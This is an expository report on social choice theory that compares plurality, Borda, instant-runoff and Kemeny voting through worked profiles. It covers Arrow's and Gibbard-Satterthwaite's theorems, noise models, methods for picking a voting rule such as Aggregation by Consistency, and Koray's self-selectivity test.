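# How to choose a voting rule by its consistency

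## What voting rules are and why they disagree

A voting rule is a procedure that turns many people's opinions into one decision. Elections use voting rules, as do hiring committees, peer review panels and song contest juries. A motor-racing season uses one too, since each race is in effect a ballot ranking the drivers. The formal study of these rules is part of social choice theory. It goes back to an eighteenth-century argument, still unresolved, between two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, over which candidate best represents a divided electorate. Reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, so a group must choose a rule before it votes, and it can't simply vote on that choice because that vote would also need a rule.

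### Ballots, profiles and the standard rules

Voting rules are usually defined for a finite set of voters and a finite set of alternatives, which are the options on the ballot. Each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. The collection of these rankings is called a profile, and a voting rule is a function from profiles to results.

Some voting rules return a winner, or several if there is a tie, while others return a ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties. A committee filling one post needs only a winner, but a funding panel that does not yet know its budget needs a ranking. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) describes how to convert each kind of result into the other. The top of a ranking gives a winner. To build a ranking from a rule that returns only winners, one can remove the winner, apply the rule to the remaining alternatives, and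 repeat until none are left.

Nearly every rule discussed here satisfies two modest requirements. Anonymity means that the rule treats all voters alike, so exchanging two people's ballots changes nothing. Neutrality means that it treats all alternatives alike. Many different rules satisfy both. Three alternatives allow six rankings, so nine voters can produce 6⁹, or 10,077,696, different profiles, and a rule may assign to each profile any of seven non-empty sets of winners. The rest of this report focuses on five rules.

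Three of the five are positional scoring rules. Such a rule gives a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot, never more for a lower position than for a higher one, and ranks the alternatives by their total points. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. Veto gives one point for every place except the last, so the alternative with the fewest last places ranks first. Borda gives points that decrease by one with each position. With *m* alternatives, first place earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and last place none.

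Instant-runoff voting, also called ranked-choice voting or the Hare rule, proceeds in rounds. An alternative ranked first on more than half the ballots wins. If there is none, the rule eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, moves those below it up on each ballot, and counts again.

The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' ballots. It uses the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings order differently, with half a point for a pair tied in either. The winner is the alternative at the top of the returned ranking.

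A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in head-to-head majority votes. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner.

### Nine voters, three winners

Suppose nine voters rank three alternatives. Four rank them *a*, *b*, *c*; three rank them *c*, *b*, *a*; and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*.

| Count | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 4 | 2 | 3 | *a* |
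| Borda (2, 1 or 0 points) | 8 | 11 | 8 | *b* |
| Veto (last places, fewest wins) | 5 | 0 | 4 | *b* |
| Instant runoff, round one | 4 | 2 | 3 | none |
| Instant runoff, round two | 4 | out | 5 | *c* |

Under Borda, *b* gets two points for each of its two first places and one point for each of its seven second places, for a total of 11. Under instant runoff, *b* is eliminated because it has only two first places. Those two ballots then pass to *c*, which overtakes *a*.

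There is an argument for each winner. More voters put *a* first than any other alternative, but five of the nine put *a* last. Nobody puts *b* last, and *b* is the Condorcet winner, beating *a* by 5 to 4 and *c* by 6 to 3, but the fewest voters put *b* first. A majority prefers *c* to *a* in a contest between those two. Kemeny's rule chooses *b* because the ranking *b*, *c*, *a* disagrees with the ballots least, on 11 of the 27 pairwise comparisons that nine voters make among three alternatives. The next best ranking, *b*, *a*, *c*, disagrees on 12. The ranking by plurality score, *a*, *c*, *b*, is the reverse of the Kemeny ranking and disagrees on 16, more than any other.

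Rules from the same family can also disagree. Suppose a positional scoring rule gives one point for first place, none for last, and some amount *w* between 0 and 1 for second. Then *a* scores 4, *b* scores 2 + 7*w* and *c* scores 3 + 2*w*, so *a* wins if *w* is below 2/7 and *b* wins if it is above. No value of *w* elects *c*. The choice of *w* therefore decides whether *a* or *b* wins, and the ballots give no reason to set it on one side of 2/7 rather than the other.

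Voting rules that disagree in constructed examples can still agree in real elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes work by Michael Regenwetter and colleagues, who analysed data from a variety of real elections and found that many supposedly irreconcilable rules, including plurality and Borda, agreed perfectly. This is reassuring about large elections of the kind they studied, but less helpful to a group that must adopt a rule before it knows whether the rules would agree on its own ballots.

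### Why no single rule settles the matter

Choosing a voting rule becomes difficult only when there are three or more alternatives. For two alternatives and an odd number of voters, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule that always produces a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and never makes a winner lose because a voter ranked it higher.

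Condorcet found that majority preferences can form a cycle. If one voter ranks three alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, a second ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*, then a majority prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and no ranking agrees with every majority.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that return a ranking. Suppose such a rule must accept any profile whatever and always return a proper ranking, never a circle. Suppose also that it meets three conditions:

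- If every voter prefers one alternative to another, so does the resulting ranking.
- The order of any two alternatives in the result depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter's preferences always become the result, whatever everyone else thinks.

With three or more alternatives, no rule does all of this.

The middle condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the one that familiar rules break. In the nine-voter example, if the two voters who rank *b*, *c*, *a* switch to *c*, *b*, *a*, each voter still ranks *a* and *c* in the same order as before. Yet plurality reverses the two, because *c* now has five first places to four for *a*. Borda, which had tied them at eight points, now puts *c* ahead by ten to eight.

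The safer conclusion to draw from Arrow's result is that every rule gives up at least one of his conditions, though the theorem does not determine which one to give up. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, have taken the result to show that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That reading requires all the conditions to be binding, and Arrow did not present them as self-evident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he regarded them as "value judgments" and recognised that it is sometimes not desirable for a rule to meet all of them.

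The second theorem concerns strategic voting, in which a voter gets a preferred outcome by misstating their preferences. Gibbard (1973) proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirming a conjecture, and Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently, so it carries both names. The theorem covers any rule that always names exactly one winner, leaves nothing to chance, and gives each of three or more alternatives some profile on which it wins. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose first choice always wins, or there is some profile on which some voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

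The nine voters illustrate this too. Under plurality, the two who prefer *b* get *a*, their last choice. If both pretend to prefer *c*, then *c* wins by 5 to 4. If only one does, *a* and *c* tie at 4 to 4, and *c* wins if the tie-break favours it.

Grossi recounts an older case from the Roman Senate, which had to decide the fate of a dead consul's freedmen. In his figures, 102 senators favoured acquittal, 101 banishment and 100 death, and banishment would have beaten either alternative head to head. The customary procedure, a vote on guilt followed by a vote on the penalty, would have led to banishment. Pliny, who was in the chair and wanted an acquittal, demanded a plurality vote instead, which acquittal would have won if everyone had voted sincerely. But the senators who favoured death misreported their preference and voted for banishment, which won.

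### Picking a rule by its axioms

Even so, there are two usual ways to choose a rule. The older tradition in social choice starts from axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a rule either has or lacks, such as anonymity, neutrality and Arrow's conditions. One decides which properties matter, then looks for the rules that have them. The appeal of this approach is that people argue about the properties openly and before anyone knows who will win. A voter who dislikes the result can at least see which principle produced it.

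Impossibility theorems rule out some attractive lists of axioms. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that even when axioms are compatible, many rules may satisfy them, which makes the choice among those rules somewhat arbitrary. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that, among rules that return winners, the positional scoring rules are exactly the ones that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, a technical continuity condition and population consistency (roughly, what two groups of voters decide separately they also decide together). These four axioms narrow the choice a great deal, but the remaining rules include plurality, Borda and those with every value of *w* on either side of 2/7, so the axioms don't determine whether *a* or *b* wins the nine-voter election.

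Theorists can add axioms until only one rule satisfies them all, as they have done for Borda. People can still disagree about the added axiom. Someone who thinks a Condorcet winner should always win will reject whichever axiom led to Borda, because Borda sometimes elects a different candidate.

### Picking a rule by a noise model

The other approach assumes that there is one true ranking of the alternatives and that each ballot is an imperfect measurement of it. A noise model gives the probability of each possible ballot for any true ranking. The maximum likelihood estimator is the rule that returns the ranking under which the observed ballots are most probable.

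Suppose there are two alternatives, *a* and *b*, and each voter independently picks the better one with probability *p* = 2/3. Two voters pick *a* and one picks *b*. If *a* is better, the probability of these ballots is *p*²(1 − *p*), or 4/27. If *b* is better, the probability is *p*(1 − *p*)², or 2/27. The ballots are twice as probable if *a* is better, so the estimator returns *a*, as majority rule does. For two alternatives, May's approach and the statistical approach both lead to majority rule.

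Condorcet's model extends the idea to more alternatives by supposing that a voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability *p*, above one half, and independently of every other pair. Each agreement between a ballot and the true ranking then contributes a factor of *p* to the likelihood, and each disagreement a factor of 1 − *p*, so the most likely ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements. This is the Kemeny ranking. For the nine voters, *b*, *c*, *a* has 11 disagreements and the plurality ranking has 16, so with *p* = 2/3 the ballots are 2⁵, or 32, times as probable under *b*, *c*, *a* as under the plurality ranking. One problem with the model is that independent judgments of pairs can form a cycle, which no ballot may contain. The Mallows model avoids this by assigning probabilities to whole rankings, with rankings further from the truth less likely. The Plackett-Luce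 model, also common, gives each alternative a strength and fills a ballot from the top down, with stronger alternatives more likely to be drawn at each step.

A different assumption about voters' errors yields a different rule. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2005 that Borda is the maximum likelihood estimator of the best alternative if the probability that a voter ranks that alternative in a given position halves with each step down the ballot. Borda and Kemeny both choose *b* on the nine ballots, but they can disagree. Condorcet constructed a profile of 81 voters in which one alternative beats both its rivals head to head, the closer contest by 41 to 40, and so tops the Kemeny ranking. Another alternative wins under Borda by 109 points to 101. The two error models therefore give different estimates of the best alternative from the same ballots.

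The statistical approach therefore turns the choice of rule into a choice of model, and the model may be wrong. Analysts can compare several models on held-out data, but this does not answer two objections from Berker and colleagues. First, many natural rules are not the maximum likelihood estimator of any noise model, so the approach excludes them whatever their merits. Second, and more fundamentally, there may be no true ranking to estimate. A jury can be wrong about whether a defendant committed the crime, but when people want different things, treating a minority ballot as a noisy reading of the majority's preferences misdescribes the disagreement. Berker and colleagues cite aligning AI systems with human preferences as a setting where such legitimate differences arise.

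### The question, and three senses of "consistency"

Axioms eliminate too few voting rules, and noise models rest on an assumption that often fails, so a group still needs a method for picking its rule. Berker and colleagues call such a method a rule picking rule. It is a function that takes a set of candidate rules and a profile of ballots and returns the rule or rules to use. The choice may depend on the ballots, so different rules can suit different electorates.

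Several proposals for making the choice appeal to consistency, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

- Consistency between levels of choice means that a rule which is good enough for choosing among alternatives should also choose itself when the group uses it to choose among rules, a property called self-selectivity.
- Consistency across groups of voters or sets of options means that a result should survive when separate electorates merge, as population consistency requires, or when someone adds a duplicate of an existing option.
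- Consistency across random halves of one electorate means that a rule should give nearly the same result on both halves, and Aggregation by Consistency (AbC), the rule picking rule that Berker and colleagues propose, selects the candidate rule whose two results differ least on average.

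## Deciding who chooses the rule, and when

Before a group can apply any test of consistency, it must decide who will choose the voting rule and when. The members can vote on the rule, leave it to experts, derive it from criteria they agree on, or apply a formula such as AbC to the ballots. They can do this before or after members cast their ballots. Timing matters because people who can guess the winner under each rule have a reason to favour one of the rules.

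### Votes about voting rules

During the 2012 French presidential election, Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2015), in *Citizens' preferences about voting rules*, invited people to a website where they could vote for the real candidates under four rules: the official two-round system, single-round plurality, instant runoff, and approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. The researchers then asked participants which rule they liked best. People tended to prefer rules that helped their favourite candidate. Ideology also mattered, since right-wing voters were more supportive of the two rules under which a voter names only one candidate. The participants chose to take part, so the findings may not hold for French voters in general. Berker and colleagues cite this study, together with a 2020 paper by Matthias Weber on voting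 systems for assemblies, as evidence that in many real cases voters simply prefer the rules that benefit their candidate.

Experts choosing a rule in the abstract disagree even though they have no candidate to protect. Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, reports a vote among 22 specialists at a 2010 workshop in Normandy on which rule their town should use to elect its mayor. They listed 18 rules and used approval voting to choose among them. Approval voting won with 15 approvals. Instant runoff received 10, Copeland's rule (which elects the alternative that wins the most head-to-head contests) 9, Kemeny 8, Borda 4 and plurality none.

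The rejection of plurality is the firmer of these results, although one participant, Nicholas Miller, noted that plurality works well in most American general elections because they have only two serious candidates. The victory of approval voting is harder to interpret. Another participant, William Gehrlein, said it was the clear winner "when voting is done by Approval Voting". Laslier recalculated the scores in several other ways and got similar orders, but every calculation used the same approval ballots, which contain no rankings. Only ten of the 22 voters approved one of approval voting and Copeland's rule but not the other, and eight of them chose approval voting. The other twelve approved both or neither, so their preference between the two is unknown. Dan Felsenthal, who approved only Copeland and Kemeny, later ranked all 18 rules and put approval voting sixteenth, two places below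 plurality. The participants also understood the question differently, with some imagining a large electorate choosing the mayor and others a city council.

### Choosing by criteria

Hannu Nurmi, who was among the 22, later proposed asking people which properties they value in a voting rule, instead of which rule they want. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri, 2025) formalizes his proposal. Each member of a group ranks the criteria, and the Borda count combines these rankings into a score for each criterion. The group then looks up which rules satisfy which criteria.

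Suzuki and colleagues work through an example with three voters, six criteria and seven rules. Two of the rules are new here. Maximin elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad, and Dodgson's rule elects the one that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. The criteria, with the scores they received, are:

- monotonicity (13): moving a winner up a ballot never makes it lose;
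- majority favourite (12): an alternative that more than half the voters rank first wins;
- Condorcet loser (11): an alternative that loses every head-to-head contest never wins;
- Condorcet winner (10): a Condorcet winner always wins;
- population consistency (9);
- Pareto (8): an alternative never wins if every voter prefers some particular rival to it.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Majority favourite | Condorcet loser | Condorcet winner | Population consistency | Pareto | Total |
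|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 54 |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 54 |
| Maximin | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 43 |
| Plurality | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 42 |
| Borda | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 41 |
| Dodgson | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 30 |
| Approval | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | 22 |

Nurmi suggested two ways to choose a rule from these scores. One is to add up the scores of the criteria that each rule satisfies, as in the last column. The other is to take the criteria in order of score and discard the rules that fail each one, stopping when the next criterion would leave no rule. Monotonicity removes Dodgson, the majority favourite criterion removes Borda and approval voting, and the Condorcet loser criterion removes maximin and plurality. Copeland and Kemeny tie under both methods.

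The totals depend heavily on who writes the list of criteria. Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner must also elect a majority favourite, because an alternative that most voters rank first beats every rival. Copeland and Kemeny therefore get points twice for nearly the same property. If the group drops the majority favourite criterion and rescores the rules on the other five, their lead over Borda shrinks from 13 points to one (37 to 36). The elimination procedure still leaves Copeland and Kemeny. Choosing by criteria makes it somewhat harder for voters to pick a rule that helps their favoured candidates, but a voter who knows the table can work out which criteria would select the rule they want.

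In *Voting by Axioms*, Schmidtlein and Endriss (2023) go further and do without a voting rule. The group starts with several sets of axioms, ranked from most to least desirable. A set forces a result on a profile if every voting rule that satisfies all its axioms returns that result. The group adopts the result forced by the highest-ranked set that forces one.

Suppose the top set contains only the requirement that a Condorcet winner must win, and the set below it contains axioms that together single out Borda. On the nine ballots from the earlier example, the top set requires *b* to win. The three-voter cycle has no Condorcet winner, so the top set doesn't constrain the outcome, and the Borda axioms produce a three-way tie. Schmidtlein and Endriss point out that this reproduces a rule Duncan Black proposed in 1958, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

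The procedure lets a group use axioms that no single rule could satisfy together, and it produces a reason for each decision. But checking whether a set of axioms forces a result can take a lot of computation, and Schmidtlein and Endriss recommend the approach mainly for high-stakes decisions by small groups with few alternatives. They leave open who ranks the sets of axioms, but they suggest ways to build that ranking from something simpler, such as a ranking of single axioms or an estimate of how hard it would be to persuade people to accept each one.

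### The regress

All these methods depend on an earlier choice. The theorists in Normandy needed a rule for voting on rules. Nurmi proposed combining the rankings of criteria with the Borda count, and also considered Kemeny's rule. Someone has to rank Schmidtlein and Endriss's sets of axioms. If each earlier choice needs its own vote, there is no obvious place to stop.

Voting on which rule to use may not settle the choice. Suppose the nine voters must choose between plurality, Borda and instant runoff, which elect *a*, *b* and *c* respectively, and each voter ranks the rules by the winners they produce. Their rankings of the rules then have the same pattern as their rankings of the alternatives, so each rule selects itself.

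One proposed solution is to accept only rules that would choose themselves. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) studies a version of this test in which a rule faces one rival at a time, and Semih Koray had earlier proved that very few rules pass against every possible rival. Another is to appeal to a principle that stands above the vote. Moshé Machover, one of the Normandy participants, called this a "meta-principle" and thought majority rule was the right one for electing a mayor, so he approved only rules that elect Condorcet winners. The case for majority rule is strongest when there are only two options, for the reasons May gave. In 2011 British voters decided by majority to keep plurality rather than adopt instant runoff for parliamentary elections, but somebody first had to choose which two rules to put on the ballot.

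Franz Dietrich proposed in 2005 that members need not agree on a rule. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) describes his procedure, in which each person names a rule, the group applies all of the named rules to the ballots, and the group adopts the result that the most people's rules produce. This respects everyone's view of how to decide, but it amounts to a plurality vote among results, so it stops the regress by assuming a rule for the final step.

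The Normandy workshop stopped at approval voting because nobody objected to it. William Zwicker had suggested it expecting the group to split, and was surprised when it did not. Many real groups probably also stop at a procedure that nobody present wants to contest. Constitutions make the stopping point explicit with an amendment rule, which may require a larger majority than ordinary business does. Either kind of stopping point gives people who lose a later vote less ground to say that their opponents invented the procedure to beat them, though it doesn't prove that the procedure is the best one.

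### Before or after the ballots

An official who has seen the nine ballots and is free to choose the rule can elect any of the three alternatives. Committing to a rule beforehand removes that power, although an incumbent with good polling can still try to change it before the election. Berker and colleagues argue that a rule picking rule also offers protection, because it gives a formal justification for rejecting other rules and so makes it harder for a powerful candidate to switch to a more convenient one.

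This protection depends on fixing the parts of the formula in advance. An official who has seen the ballots still has some control over the winner if they can add or remove candidate rules, choose the distance measure, or choose how to break ties between rules. Berker and colleagues estimate AbC's averages from a sample of random splits, usually ten in their experiments. When two rules are close, a new sample might reverse their order, so the group should also settle the number of splits and the source of randomness in advance.

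Choosing the rule separately for each profile lets it suit the ballots. Berker and colleagues examined elections in American cities and found that no single rule was the most consistent in all of them. But choosing this way is less transparent. If officials announce that they used Borda, a listener will infer that they would also have used it if people had voted differently. That inference is false if the officials picked Borda only because of these ballots. Abramowitz and Mattei call this "counterfactual deception". It matters to a listener who wants Borda to be used whatever the ballots, but not to one who only wants the Borda winner to win on these ballots.

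They give a small example in which picking a rule afresh for each profile appears to please more people than it does. There are two possible profiles and two possible results, *x* and *y*. One member wants *x* on the first profile and *y* on the second, and doesn't mind how the group reaches those results. Another accepts only the rule "always *x*", and a third accepts only "always *y*". If the group picks "always *x*" for the first profile and "always *y*" for the second, two of the three members seem satisfied each time. But the group's procedure as a whole returns *x* on the first profile and *y* on the second, which only the first member accepts. Locking in "always *x*" would satisfy two members on the first profile and one on the second.

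When a group uses a formula to pick a rule afresh for each election, the formula and its candidate rules together make up one voting rule, which assigns a result to every possible profile. A group that publishes the formula and candidate rules in advance has therefore committed to a voting rule, though voters will find it hard to follow. The combined rule may also lack properties that every candidate rule has. Under AbC, for instance, moving an alternative up a ballot can harm it by changing which rule applies.

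A compromise is to run the formula on ballots from past elections, adopt the rule it selects and keep that rule for a stated period. Formula One kept one points scale from 1991 to 2002 and another from 2003 to 2009, so drivers in most seasons raced under a scale they already knew. For an elected body, delaying the first use of a newly adopted rule would make it harder for incumbents to predict whom the change will help. The disadvantage is that future voters may differ from those whose ballots were used to select the rule.

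### When ballots also determine the rule

If the formula uses the current ballots, each ballot adds support to some alternatives and also helps determine how the group will count that support. A voter can exploit the second effect.

The nine-voter example shows this. Suppose AbC chooses only between plurality and Borda, and its averages are calculated exactly over all random splits. The average distance between the two sides is about 1.74 for Borda and 1.87 for plurality, out of a possible 3, so AbC selects Borda and *b* wins. If one of the four voters who rank *a*, *b*, *c* submits *a*, *c*, *b* instead, plurality's average stays the same, since it depends only on first places, but Borda's rises to about 2.26. AbC then selects plurality, and *a*, that voter's favorite, wins. The false ballot would have gained nothing under either rule alone, because *a* was already winning under plurality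 and *b* would still have won under Borda, with 10 points to 9 for *c* and 8 for *a*.

No choice of formula can remove the problem entirely. A formula and its candidate rules together form a voting rule, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any combination that meets its conditions. Under such a combination, unless one voter is a dictator, a voter will sometimes get a better outcome by submitting a false ranking.

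The remaining hope is to make useful lies hard to find. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2012) studied this in *Combining Voting Rules Together*, for a different way of using several rules. Their method collects the winners under each rule and, if they differ, applies the same rules again to those winners alone. With two winners left, familiar rules reduce to a majority vote between them. If a round eliminates nobody, a tie-break decides. The group still has to choose its rules with care, because the result can depend on which ones it combines. On the nine ballots, combining plurality with Borda sends *a* and *b* to a runoff, which *b* wins by 5 to 4. Combining plurality with instant runoff sends *a* and *c* to a runoff, which *c* wins by 5 to 4. With all three rules, every alternative goes through, so the tie-break decides the election.

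Narodytska and colleagues proved that the runoff can inherit good properties from just one of its rules. If one rule always elects a Condorcet winner, and the tie-break does too, then so does the combination. The same holds for electing a majority favourite and for never electing a Condorcet loser. Other properties disappear. Combining any two scoring rules that can elect different winners destroys population consistency, and combining plurality with Borda destroys monotonicity. Their example of the latter has 16 voters:

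- six rank *b*, *c*, *a*;
- four rank *c*, *a*, *b*;
- three rank *a*, *b*, *c*;
- three rank *a*, *c*, *b*.

Borda elects *c*. Plurality has a tie between *a* and *b*, which the tie-break gives to *a*. In the runoff, *c* beats *a* by 10 to 6. If one of the voters who rank *a*, *c*, *b* moves *c* to the top, *a* loses a first place and *b* becomes the plurality winner. Then *b* beats *c* in the runoff by 9 to 7, so *c* loses the election because of the extra support.

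Their results on strategic voting are mixed. They considered an election with three alternatives and voters of unequal weight, in which a coalition wants to know whether it can make its favourite win. There are efficient methods of finding out for plurality alone and for Copeland alone. For the runoff between the two rules, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Several other pairs of rules remain easy to manipulate. When all votes count equally, a single voter can efficiently find a successful false ballot, if one exists, for the runoff between any two positional scoring rules, including plurality and Borda. NP-completeness also concerns only the hardest cases, so the ballots in an actual election may be much easier to exploit.

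These theorems concern the runoff and do not carry over to AbC. Berker and colleagues treat the voters' rankings as fixed and leave strategic voting to future work. They add that strategic voting complicates judging a new rule by running AbC on old ballots, because people might have voted differently under the new rule. Locking in the selected rule before the next election at least prevents voters from using their ballots in that election to change the rule.

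## Checking whether a rule would choose itself

A group that adopts a voting rule may later use that rule to vote on whether to keep it, and the rule may select a replacement. Some theorists consider this a defect. They would accept only rules that select themselves, which would end the regress of needing a rule to choose a rule. The strict form of their test assumes that voters know every ballot when they compare rules, while a looser form assumes they know only how often each voter is likely to want change.

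### How voters compare rules

Suppose voters care only about who wins. A voter who prefers *x* to *y* will prefer a rule that elects *x* to a rule that elects *y*, so a profile of rankings over alternatives produces a profile of rankings over rules. The group can apply any neutral rule to the profile over rules, because a neutral rule works as well on a list of rules as on a list of candidates.

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, built a test on this idea. The test starts with a profile and a finite list of neutral rules that includes the rule being tested. Voters rank the rules by how they rank the winners those rules produce, and the tested rule then chooses from the list using these new rankings. The rule is self-selective at that profile, relative to that list, if it selects itself. It is universally self-selective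 if it does so at every profile and for every such list.

Two rules often elect the same alternative, which leaves every voter indifferent between them, but a ballot still has to rank them in some order. A rule passes the test if it selects itself under at least one way of ordering the tied rules. Koray and Slinko explain in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* why a stricter requirement would be useless. If every rule on the list elects the same alternative, voters may rank the rules in any order, so a rule that had to select itself under every ordering would have to ignore the ballots.

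The assumption that voters care only about who wins is strong. Koray and Slinko mention work by Nicolas Houy in which people judge rules on principle, so someone might oppose a dictatorship even if they expect to benefit from it. The French voters whom Blais and colleagues surveyed fell somewhere between caring only about who wins and judging rules on principle.

### Borda selects plurality, and plurality selects Borda

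*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* gives an example with five voters and four alternatives. Three voters rank the alternatives *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* and two rank them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Plurality elects *x* by three first places to two. Borda elects *y*, which has 12 points to 9 for *x*, 7 for *z* and 2 for *w*.

The same five people now vote on which of the two rules to use. The three who prefer *x* to *y* rank plurality first, and the other two rank Borda first. With only two options, Borda gives one point for a first place and none for a second, so it selects plurality over itself by 3 points to 2.

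Plurality fails on a second profile:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | *y* | *w* | *z* |
| 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| 3 | *y* | *w* | *z* | *x* |
| 4 | *z* | *y* | *w* | *x* |
| 5 | *w* | *y* | *z* | *x* |

Here plurality elects *x*, which has two first places while each of the others has one. Borda elects *y*, with 11 points to 6 for *x*. Voters 3, 4 and 5 all prefer *y* to *x*, so they prefer Borda to plurality. In a plurality vote between the two rules, Borda wins by 3 to 2.

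Both failures occur because plurality, veto, Borda, instant runoff and Kemeny all become simple majority rule when there are two options. When any of them is used to choose between itself and a rival, it will select the rival if a majority prefers the rival's winner. A rule that doesn't elect the Condorcet winner, when there is one, will therefore be replaced by a rival that does.

A rule can select itself from a long list of rules but not from a shorter one. In the nine-voter election, plurality selects itself when the list also includes Borda and instant runoff. Without instant runoff, plurality selects Borda by 5 to 4. Koray and Slinko give a 19-voter profile on which Borda, plurality, plurality with a runoff, and any rule that elects Condorcet winners produce four different winners, and each of the four selects itself from the full list. In a two-way vote against the rule that elects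 the Condorcet winner, Borda and plurality with a runoff would each lose by 10 to 9, and plurality would lose by 13 to 6.

### Why only dictatorships always pass

Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective only if it is dictatorial. A rule is unanimous if an alternative wins whenever every voter ranks it first. The theorem applies to rules that always return exactly one winner and work for any number of alternatives.

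The proof shows that a self-selecting neutral rule must satisfy a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, in which removing losing alternatives never changes the winner. Suppose such a rule *F* elects *x* on some profile, and let *y* be any losing alternative. Some neutral rule *G* elects *y* on that profile, and each voter ranks *F* and *G* as they rank *x* and *y*. *F* must select itself from this pair, so by neutrality it must also elect *x* when only *x* and *y* are on the ballot. Adding rival rules that elect other losing alternatives extends the argument to larger sets.

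This lets us rank *x* above *y* if *F* elects *x* from those two alone. These rankings can't form a cycle, because a winner chosen from three alternatives must also beat each of the other two in a two-way contest, and in a cycle every alternative loses one. Together they therefore form a proper ranking, in which the order of any two alternatives depends only on how voters order those two. Unanimity ensures that the ranking respects any preference all the voters share. Arrow's theorem then implies that the rule is a dictatorship.

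If a rule elects *a* in Condorcet's three-voter cycle, two of the three voters prefer *c*. The neutral rule that always follows the voter who ranks *c* first would elect *c*, so any rule that settles two-way contests by majority will choose that dictatorship over itself. By symmetry, the same problem arises if the rule elects *b* or *c*, so all five standard rules fail.

A dictatorship passes this test. No other rule gives the dictator a better outcome, so the dictator can rank dictatorship first among the rules, and that ranking decides the choice. Without the unanimity requirement, a rule that always elects a particular voter's last choice also passes, because that voter can rank the rule last, which makes it choose itself.

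Under this test, even a respectable rule can select a dictatorship. In an example from Koray and Slinko, two voters rank five alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and a third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Borda elects *b* with 9 points to 8 for *a*. The first voter's dictatorship elects *a*, which two of the three voters prefer to *b*. When the voters use Borda to choose between Borda and that dictatorship, the dictatorship wins 2 to 1, because voters in the model consider only the current election and not later ones.

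Koray also showed that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective exactly when it resists strategic voting and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The test therefore runs into the difficulties that Arrow and Gibbard had already found.

### One rival at a time

Few groups choose from an arbitrary list of voting rules. In 1918, 66.8% of Swiss voters chose proportional representation over a three-round majority system. In 1993 New Zealanders replaced plurality with a mixed-member proportional system, with 53.6% of the vote. Plurality with two options is majority rule, so New Zealanders in effect used plurality to reject plurality. British voters kept it in a similar vote in 2011.

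*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that a neutral rule selects itself against each neutral rival one at a time if and only if it selects itself from every finite list. So no more neutral rules pass when they face only a single rival.

The proof of independence above needs only one rival at a time, so it applies to any rule that passes all the two-way tests. Suppose such a rule, *F*, selects some rival *G* from a longer list, however the voters order tied rules. By independence, *F* would also select *G* if the two were alone. But *F* passes the two-way test, so it must select itself from that pair under some other ordering of tied rules. This is possible only if *F* and *G* elect the same alternative, leaving the voters indifferent between them. Every voter could then swap *F* and *G* on the longer ballot, and a neutral *F* would select itself, contrary to the assumption.

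Limiting the test to two-way votes therefore has no advantage or disadvantage. A non-dictatorial rule can pass only if some profiles or some rival rules are excluded.

### What each restriction concedes

One restriction is to consider only profiles that have a Condorcet winner. The 2025 paper proves that, on these profiles, a neutral, anonymous and unanimous rule selects itself if and only if it elects the Condorcet winner. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner can't lose a two-way vote to a rival rule, because a majority prefers its winner to any other candidate. Any rule that elects someone else loses to it.

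This is the strongest positive result the test has produced, and it separates familiar rules. Plurality, Borda and instant runoff each fail on some of these profiles. But Kemeny, Copeland and Duncan Black's rule all elect Condorcet winners, so the test can't distinguish them. They differ only when there is no Condorcet winner, and the theorem doesn't apply then. A group adopting a rule in advance usually can't guarantee that its ballots will always produce a Condorcet winner.

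Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives lie along a line, such as possible tax rates, and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. Bülent Ünel avoided Koray's impossibility result by allowing only single-peaked profiles. The result therefore applies to tax rates but probably not to a choice among job applicants, who differ in too many respects to fit on a line.

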